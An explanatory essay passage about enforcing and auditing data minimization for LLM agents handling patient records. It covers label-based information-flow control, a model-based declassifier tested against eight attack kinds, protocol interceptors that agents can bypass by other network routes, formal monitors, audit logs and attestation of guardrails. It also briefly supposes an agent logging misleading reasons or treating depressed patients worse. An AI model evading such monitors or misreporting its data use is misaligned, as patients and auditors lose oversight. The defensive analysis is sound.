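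Even the best arrangement left many calls under the sensitive label. Someone or something therefore has to decide when it is safe to remove a label, a step called declassification. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes *FlowSeal*, a system in which a separate language model makes that decision. An ordinary program intercepts every outgoing call. If the agent has read protected records and the recipient isn't approved, the separate model compares the message with those records and answers only "safe" or "blocked". It doesn't see the conversation, so an outsider can't argue with it. It would presumably let "Check on appeal" through.

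Across eight kinds of attack, the system leaked between 0 and 3.3 percent of the protected items. It completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks, slightly fewer than the 75.9 percent completed with the best prompt-based defense. But none of the harmless tasks required protected data, so the completion rate doesn't measure how well the system handles a proper disclosure, such as sending a diagnosis to an insurer. The system's guarantee is also weaker than Fides's, because it fails whenever the separate model wrongly outputs "safe".

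### Permitted recipients and necessary data

Suppose Lindt's insurer also paid for her fertility treatment. The clinic would reasonably label those records as readable by the insurer. An agent working on the back scan appeal could then open the fertility records and send them with the appeal, even though the appeal doesn't need them. Every check in Fides would pass, because the insurer is allowed to read each page.

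Labels do discourage some excess reading. If the agent opens a psychiatric note that only the clinic may read, basic tracking blocks the whole appeal from going to the insurer. But the block comes after the model has read the note, and it works only when the unneeded data have a stricter label than the needed data. If the agent read ten years of records about Lindt's back when it needed two months of them, the appeal would still go through because the extra records have the same label.

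Lee and colleagues also distinguish authorized access from necessary access, since an agent may be authorized to open PHI that its task doesn't require. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends giving each agent the fewest permissions it can work with, then adding labels. That order makes sense because narrow access limits what the model reads, and labels limit where it can send what it has read. A clinic could add a gate that checks necessity, or a program that rewrites a call's arguments, but both need a standard for what is necessary.

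The clinic could instead write labels for each task, so that during the appeal the insurer could read only the records linked to the denied claim. The check would then enforce necessity as well as destination, but only because a person had already decided which records the appeal needed and put that decision into the label.

### Preferences carried by the tool protocol

Users could make some of these decisions themselves. In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues proposed sending people's privacy preferences along with an agent's tool calls. They used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Of the 22 companies they examined, 16 use MCP in their own products. MCP has no field for privacy preferences, so the researchers put them in its general-purpose "meta" field. Programs called interceptors sit between the agent and a tool and can inspect,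 change or block each message.

In one of the eight prototypes, a patient asks an assistant what her blood pressure reading means, and the assistant retrieves her medical records to answer. Without any preferences set, the conversation also goes to an analytics log, a dataset for training models and a drug advertising platform. With preferences set, the system blocks all three and she gets the same answer. The assistant reads the same records either way, so the preferences limit only secondary uses of the data.

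Another prototype deals with tools that gain powers over time. Suppose a user lets a productivity assistant open files and search the web. Six months later, an update adds a tool that sends email and one that tracks behavior. The prototype compares every call with the kinds of tool the user originally accepted, so both new tools stay off until the user approves them. A hospital's agents need the same protection, because a vendor's update could give a narrow tool more access than it needs.

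An interceptor can enforce a preference only on traffic that passes through it, so an agent with another route to the network can bypass the check. This is one reason to combine interceptors with lists of permitted destinations like Maiti's. Once data reach another company, that company can choose whether to honor the preference. In a prototype that researched a phone on eight publishers' sites, the publishers that honored the preference stopped logging the agent's calls, but the log kept by the model's provider hardly changed.

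Where the check happens also matters. A web search prototype stopped saving guesses about a user's health and finances but still made them. To prevent the guesses, it would have to block the program that makes them before it runs, which isn't possible when the same general model both answers the question and makes the guesses.

### Who writes the necessity policy

Once a clinic has decided what data each task needs, these systems can enforce much of that decision without trusting the model. The table gives four rules that Lindt's clinic might write for appeals.

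| Rule | What can enforce it | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent may open only notes linked to the denied claim | A tool with a fixed filter | Someone linked the wrong note |
| The diagnosis may go to the insurer but not the calendar company | A label check before each call | The agent's choices hint at the diagnosis |
| The agent may contact only the insurer, the therapy practice and the model's vendor | A network rule | The agent sends a permitted recipient too much |
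| No one may use the appeal for advertising | An interceptor | A recipient ignores the preference |

HIPAA makes the clinic responsible for such rules, but the company that sells the record system decides how finely a clinic can divide access, and tool developers decide what a lookup returns. The research systems mostly take their policies from existing information. Costa and colleagues suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, and Shim and colleagues suggest using a system's existing access lists. Those sources record who may see something, but not which facts an appeal or a prescription requires.

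The people who do the work know that. A billing manager knows which documents win an appeal, and a doctor knows which omissions could hurt a patient. A model could draft the rules from past cases, and the staff could correct them. That would be safer than having a model judge every call, because the staff could review each rule once, before it affected anyone, and an attacker couldn't change it during a task.

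Strict enforcement makes mistakes in the rules more serious. If the prescription policy omits allergy data, the system will withhold it every time, even when the agent requests it. Like gates, these systems therefore need a logged override, and clinics need to test each policy for missing data as well as excess data.

Patients have only a limited say in a clinic's policy, but a patient who pays for a service in full can generally require the clinic not to tell her insurer about it. If Lindt had paid for her fertility treatment herself and made that request, the clinic could take the insurer off the list of permitted readers for those records, and the check would stop the appeals agent from attaching them.

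## Whether minimization can be proved or audited

Even if a program enforces a clinic's rules, an auditor or a patient may want evidence that the agent followed the rules and that the rules allowed no more data than each task needed. Computer scientists studying a version of this problem for ordinary programs proved that an outside observer can catch a simple program collecting too much data, but can rarely confirm that a program collects only what it needs. An LLM agent is harder to check because its output varies from run to run and no formula defines what its task requires.

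### A benefit check that collects exact salaries

*Data Minimisation* (Antignac, Sands and Schneider, 2016) gives the example of a program that decides whether an employee qualifies for a benefit. It collects the employee's exact salary, from $0 to $100,000, and returns "true" if the salary is below $10,000 and "false" otherwise. The employer needs to know only whether the salary is below $10,000.

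The researchers treat the program as an exact statement of its own purpose, so any detail that can't change the output is unnecessary. Pinisetty, Antignac and colleagues (2018), in *Monitoring Data Minimisation*, define a program F as minimal for a set of possible inputs I′ if:

for all i₁ and i₂ in I′, if i₁ ≠ i₂ then F(i₁) ≠ F(i₂)

Any two different inputs the program can receive must produce different outputs. The benefit check fails this test because it returns "true" for both a $5,000 and an $8,000 salary.

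A filter can fix this by replacing every salary below $10,000 with 1,000 and every other salary with 10,000. The decisions stay the same, but the program receives only two possible inputs. Each produces a different output, so the program is minimal. If the filter runs on the employee's device, the employer never collects the salary. If it runs on the employer's server, it can limit only how the salary is used later, much like a minimizer that reads a patient's whole chart.

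The filter matters because the employer might secretly use the salary for something else. Antignac and colleagues measure what an observer can learn about an input u from the output of a program f as the set of inputs that would give the same output:

K(f, u) = {v : f(v) = f(u)}

If an employee earns $8,000, someone who sees only the benefit decision can narrow the salary to 10,000 whole-dollar amounts, while the unfiltered input reveals the exact salary. With the filter, even a hidden second program can learn only what the decision reveals.

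The necessary detail can also differ from person to person. In another example, a program converts the number of flights a traveler took last year, from 0 to 100, into a loyalty status. Pinisetty and colleagues' method sorted the possible numbers into 17 groups. A traveler who took 15 flights has to disclose the exact number, but one who took 60 has to disclose only that it was at least 30. A list of permitted fields that can only include or omit the number can't make this distinction.

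### What an outside observer can confirm

A single run can't show that the benefit check collects too much. If the program receives 5,000 and returns "true", a good filter may be replacing every low salary with 5,000. The observer has to compare at least two runs. Computer scientists call this kind of property, which concerns a set of runs, a hyperproperty. By contrast, a single run can show that an agent broke an access rule by opening a forbidden record.

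Pinisetty and colleagues designed a monitor that watches the inputs a program receives and the outputs it returns. For the benefit check, it would reach these verdicts:

| Runs observed so far | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| 5,000 gives "true" | Unknown |
| 5,000 gives "true"; 11,000 gives "false" | Unknown |
| 5,000 gives "true"; 11,000 gives "false"; 8,000 gives "true" | Not minimal |

No later run can reverse the last verdict. But many runs without a repeated output don't prove the program is minimal, because the next run might produce one. The researchers show that the monitor can confirm minimality only if it knows every possible input and has seen them all. When they added the correct filter and fed in random salaries, the monitor never reached a verdict.

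Testers can do better before deployment, when they control the inputs. If the list of possible inputs is short enough, they can try every one, get a definite answer and build the right filter from the results. For the flight program, this took less than 0.02 seconds. Analyzing the source code can also cover every possible run, but Antignac and colleagues' method for doing so needs extra help with programs that contain loops.

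### Facts that matter only in combination

Most decisions depend on several facts. Suppose a benefit goes to anyone who earns less than $10,000 or is over 60. Age makes no difference for someone who earns $5,000, but it decides the case for someone who earns $15,000.

The researchers therefore use a weaker definition, distributed minimality, for programs that collect data from several sources. Under this definition, the program needs to distinguish two ages if the difference would change the result for at least one salary. To prove a violation, an observer would have to show that the two ages give the same result for every salary. Pinisetty and colleagues conclude that an outside observer cannot generally prove either compliance or a violation.

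The same problem arises with allergies. A penicillin allergy usually has no effect on a prescription for blood pressure, but knowing about it could save the patient's life when the doctor considers amoxicillin. Even if an auditor finds 500 prescriptions that the allergy field didn't change, the agent may still need it. Pinisetty and colleagues also offer a stricter definition whose violations are easier to detect, but under that definition, one pair of identical blood pressure prescriptions would be enough to make the allergy field excessive.

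Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues prove a similar limit for a broad class of hyperproperties in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (2019). They propose a monitor that also analyzes the program's code, which can sometimes establish that no combination of other inputs would matter. The monitor can still be inconclusive, and it relies on code with explicit rules, whereas a language model's decisions come from billions of weights.

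### Why the definition doesn't work for an LLM agent

Pinisetty and colleagues assume that a program always produces the same output from the same input, and leave other programs to future work. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so an auditor has to compare success rates over many runs. Suppose an agent books the right appointment in 95 percent of runs with a certain field and 93 percent without it. The auditor would need about 2,200 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, by a standard calculation.

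Free text also makes the formal test too easy to pass. If every input produces a differently worded letter, no output repeats, so the monitor never detects a violation. A program that copies its whole input into its output is minimal under the definition, so an agent that pasted Rosa Lindt's entire chart into her insurance appeal would pass. The definition is useful only after someone has decided what the output should contain.

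One line of code states the purpose of the benefit check, but a receptionist's request leaves much of its purpose unstated. An auditor can't infer the rest from the model's behavior. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) points out that we don't know which inputs a learned model's decision requires, and that the model may use less important ones as shortcuts. Suppose an agent gives later appointments to patients with depression. The output depends on the diagnosis, so the formal definition counts the diagnosis as necessary, even though the clinic should treat its influence as a fault.

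In a clinic, which data are necessary also depends on how good the result must be. Two appeals can differ in every sentence and both succeed. An auditor could require a minimum quality instead of an identical output, as in the search for the least revealing prompt, but the audit's finding would then depend on the grader and the threshold. An auditor also cannot test every input, because thirty yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations and a chart contains far more than thirty facts.

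### Three claims a clinic might make

Without a formal proof, an auditor has to rely on practical evidence, which may support one claim about an agent but not another. Suppose the clinic reports that its agent used only the minimum necessary data for Lindt's appeal over her back scan. It could mean any of these:

- **Enforcement:** the agent read and sent only what the clinic's policy allowed.
- **Minimality:** the policy allowed only what the appeal needed.
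- **No influence:** a particular fact, such as her history of depression, didn't affect the letter.

Each claim can be true while the others are false. A policy that allows access to the whole chart is easy to enforce but far from minimal. An agent might violate the policy by opening psychiatric notes and still write the same letter it would have written without them. It might also follow a minimal policy but misuse a permitted fact, for example by using a patient's date of birth to find her record and then arguing less forcefully for her because she is older.

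### Access logs

HIPAA already requires the clinic to keep some evidence. Section 164.312(b) of the Security Rule, in eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic PHI. Section 164.312 also refers to access by "persons or software programs" and requires unique identifiers for tracking users. The clinic can separate the agent's lookups from the receptionist's by giving the agent its own account.

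The HIPAA Security Rule doesn't specify what a log must contain or how often someone must review it (HHS, *Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls*, 2017). Proposed changes would require yearly compliance audits and yearly written verification that contractors have certain technical safeguards (McDermott, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*). Davis Wright Tremaine expects HHS to adopt only some of its proposals (*HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes*, 2026).

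Clinics that use FHIR have a standard format for audit records. HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* describes fields for who did what, where, when and why. The reason is optional and usually a broad code. For example, a sample record from the Uzbekistan Digital Health Platform gives the reason as "TREAT", which would fit almost any lookup by a doctor's agent. A more useful optional field links the event to a specific order or task, so the clinic could connect each lookup to Lindt's appeal. An ordinary program, rather than the model, should fill in this field, because a model that misjudges what data it needs could also record a misleading reason.

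Lee and colleagues recommend logging the purpose and task of every tool call, though they didn't test such logs. An auditor could compare each entry with the policy for that task. If the log is complete and the entries comply, that is good evidence that the policy was enforced. HL7 expects both the application and the record server to log the same event, to help reveal gaps. If the server recorded a lookup that is missing from the agent's log, the auditor would know to investigate.

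Logs provide weaker evidence of minimality. Suppose the agent opened psychiatric notes in 30 of 200 rescheduling tasks and completed the other 170 equally well without them. The notes were probably unnecessary in those 30 tasks, but those tasks may have been harder. Logs also show only that the agent retrieved a note, not whether the note influenced the result.

The logs can contain PHI. A FHIR audit record can store the search terms, and a search for Lindt's HIV results reveals something about her even if it finds nothing. HL7's draft of the next FHIR version describes audit records as very sensitive and calls for tightly controlled access. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), a proposal for auditing agents' tool use, also recommends data minimization and retention limits for logs.

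These limits conflict with the auditor's need for detail. To rerun a task exactly, an auditor needs everything the model read, which may mean keeping another copy of the chart. The clinic could log only record and field names for most tasks and keep the full context for a small sample, deleting it after a short period. Replacing values with hashes, which are codes calculated from the data, gives weak protection when a field has few possible values. A century has about 36,500 possible birth dates, so someone could hash them all and look for a match. Using a secret key in the calculation would prevent this as long as the key stayed secret.

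### Canaries and removal tests

A canary in an outgoing message shows that the agent disclosed something from a particular record. Its absence proves much less, because the agent may have read the record without repeating it, or paraphrased what it read.

Canaries can therefore show that enforcement failed, but not that it worked. They are best used in the records of made-up patients, because a false phone number in a real chart could delay someone's care. They are also poor tests of whether data influenced an agent's reasoning. An invented passport number shouldn't affect clinical reasoning, so planting one won't show an auditor whether a diagnosis did.

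A removal test is more informative. The auditor runs a task with a piece of data, runs it again without that data, and compares the results. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this with search agents by deleting one of ten retrieved documents and replaying the task from that point, keeping all earlier steps the same. If the model's output is partly random, the auditor should also repeat the unedited run to see how much the results vary by chance.

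An average can hide a large effect. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), language models audited other agents' work and tried to find where an error began. The researchers deleted the field containing the agents' own conclusion.

| Auditing model | Agents' suggestion | Correct with the field | Correct without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Correct | 70.5% | 55.7% |
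| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Correct | 80.6% | 71.6% |

Claude Haiku's overall accuracy, weighted by the number of cases, was about 61 percent with the field and 62 percent without it. The field helped greatly in some cases and misled the model in others, but an auditor who looked only at the average would think it hardly mattered. A clinic should therefore compare results separately for different kinds of patient and deliberately test unusual cases. If a fact matters for one patient in a thousand, a random sample of 300 patients has a 74 percent chance of including no such patient.

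Removing data can also make a task fail even when the agent doesn't need the data's content. In *DetourBench* (2026), a benchmark for interactive agents, deleting any of 309 of the 314 items on the best routes made the goal unreachable. The tasks made each item a prerequisite for later ones, so this result shows that the routes required those items, but it doesn't show that their content mattered. Similarly, if a clinic's booking software opens only after the agent visits the patient's identity page, removing that page would stop the booking even though the agent didn't need the passport number on it.

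For four tasks, the benchmark also changes or removes key facts. As a control, it replaces irrelevant records, which left the decision unchanged, as expected. A clinic could copy this method with made-up patients and simulated tools, so that the reruns don't send real messages.

Even careful reruns sometimes give different results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested claims about how edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior, and about 90 percent held up in a repeat of the experiment. Asking the model what would change its decision takes less work, but *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found such explanations unreliable.

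### Proof that a filter ran

A clinic usually can't see whether a vendor ran the privacy filter it promised. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, address this with a trusted execution environment, a protected area in which hardware isolates a running program. Their method, a form of remote attestation, works as follows:

1. The developer loads a public filter into the protected area, inside a program that controls the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. The system calculates a hash of this code.
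2. The developer adds the private agent, which can communicate only through that program.
3. For each response, the system signs a statement containing the code's hash and a hash of the request and response.
4. The user checks the signature and compares the code's hash with that of the published filter.

The check caught every simulated case of tampering: 10 with modified filter code, 100 with an altered statement and 100 with an altered response. Running the system in the protected area made it 25 to 38 percent slower, and each signed statement added a tenth of a second. The server cost about 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent, which most clinics could afford. The user still has to trust the cloud provider, in this case Amazon, to measure the code correctly.

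Jin and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove safety. One of the filters they used caught only 54 percent of unsafe content, and the proof is just as valid when the filter misses something. Because the filter is public, a dishonest developer can also look for ways around it.

They tested filters for unsafe content and factual errors, but the same method could show that a vendor ran a published minimizer. It wouldn't show that the minimizer chose the right data or that the vendor kept no other copy of the chart. The design doesn't try to hide requests or responses from the company that runs the agent.

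Signed logs don't need special hardware. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the program that runs an agent signs a receipt for every tool call. Each receipt contains the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output, and changing any of these later invalidates the signature. However, an operator who controls that program could leave out a call or sign a false receipt.

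*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving a call sign the receipt instead. For Lindt's appeal, the therapy practice would sign a record of what the clinic's agent requested. This would be strong evidence of whether the agent asked for session dates or for all her records. The scheme works only with services that take part, and it doesn't cover what the model read inside the clinic.

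### What an auditor can verify today

| Claim | Evidence against it | Evidence for it | Can an auditor verify it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enforcement | A forbidden lookup in a log, or a canary in a message | Complete logs from separate systems, and proof that the declared filter ran | Yes, for the routes the evidence covers |
| Minimality | The task still succeeds across varied cases without a permitted field | Exhaustive tests or code analysis | Only for small programs with known inputs |
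| No influence | Changing the fact changes the result across repeated runs | Proof that neither the fact nor any clue to it reached the model | Only if the model never received it |

An antidepressant on Lindt's medication list could reveal her history even if the word "depression" never reached the model. When a fact has reached the model, reruns can show that it had an influence, but a finite number of reruns can't rule out a small or rare one. Information-flow control can provide proof about what a given tool call sends, but not about which calls the agent chooses to make.

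A clinic can make more of the process provable by moving decisions out of the model. Suppose the insurer only needs to know whether Lindt completed six weeks of physical therapy. A program at the therapy practice could read her session dates and return "yes" or "no". Testers could check the program's rule, and the clinic's agent would never receive the dates. If the insurer demands the dates as proof, an ordinary program could attach them to the finished letter without showing them to the model.

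This doesn't work for open-ended tasks, such as explaining how an illness has changed over several years. For those, clinicians need to review which data the agent may read, and the clinic's removal tests need to include unusual patients. HIPAA requires reasonable efforts rather than mathematical proof, so the clinic could satisfy a regulator with written reasons for each category of data, supported by tests and logs.

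Patients could check some of this themselves. HL7's draft lets clinics use audit records to tell patients how their data were used, with sensitive details hidden. Rosa Lindt could use such a report to confirm that the agent hadn't opened her fertility records during the appeal. But if the report listed ten notes about her back, she would still have to rely on someone's judgment about whether two would have been enough.
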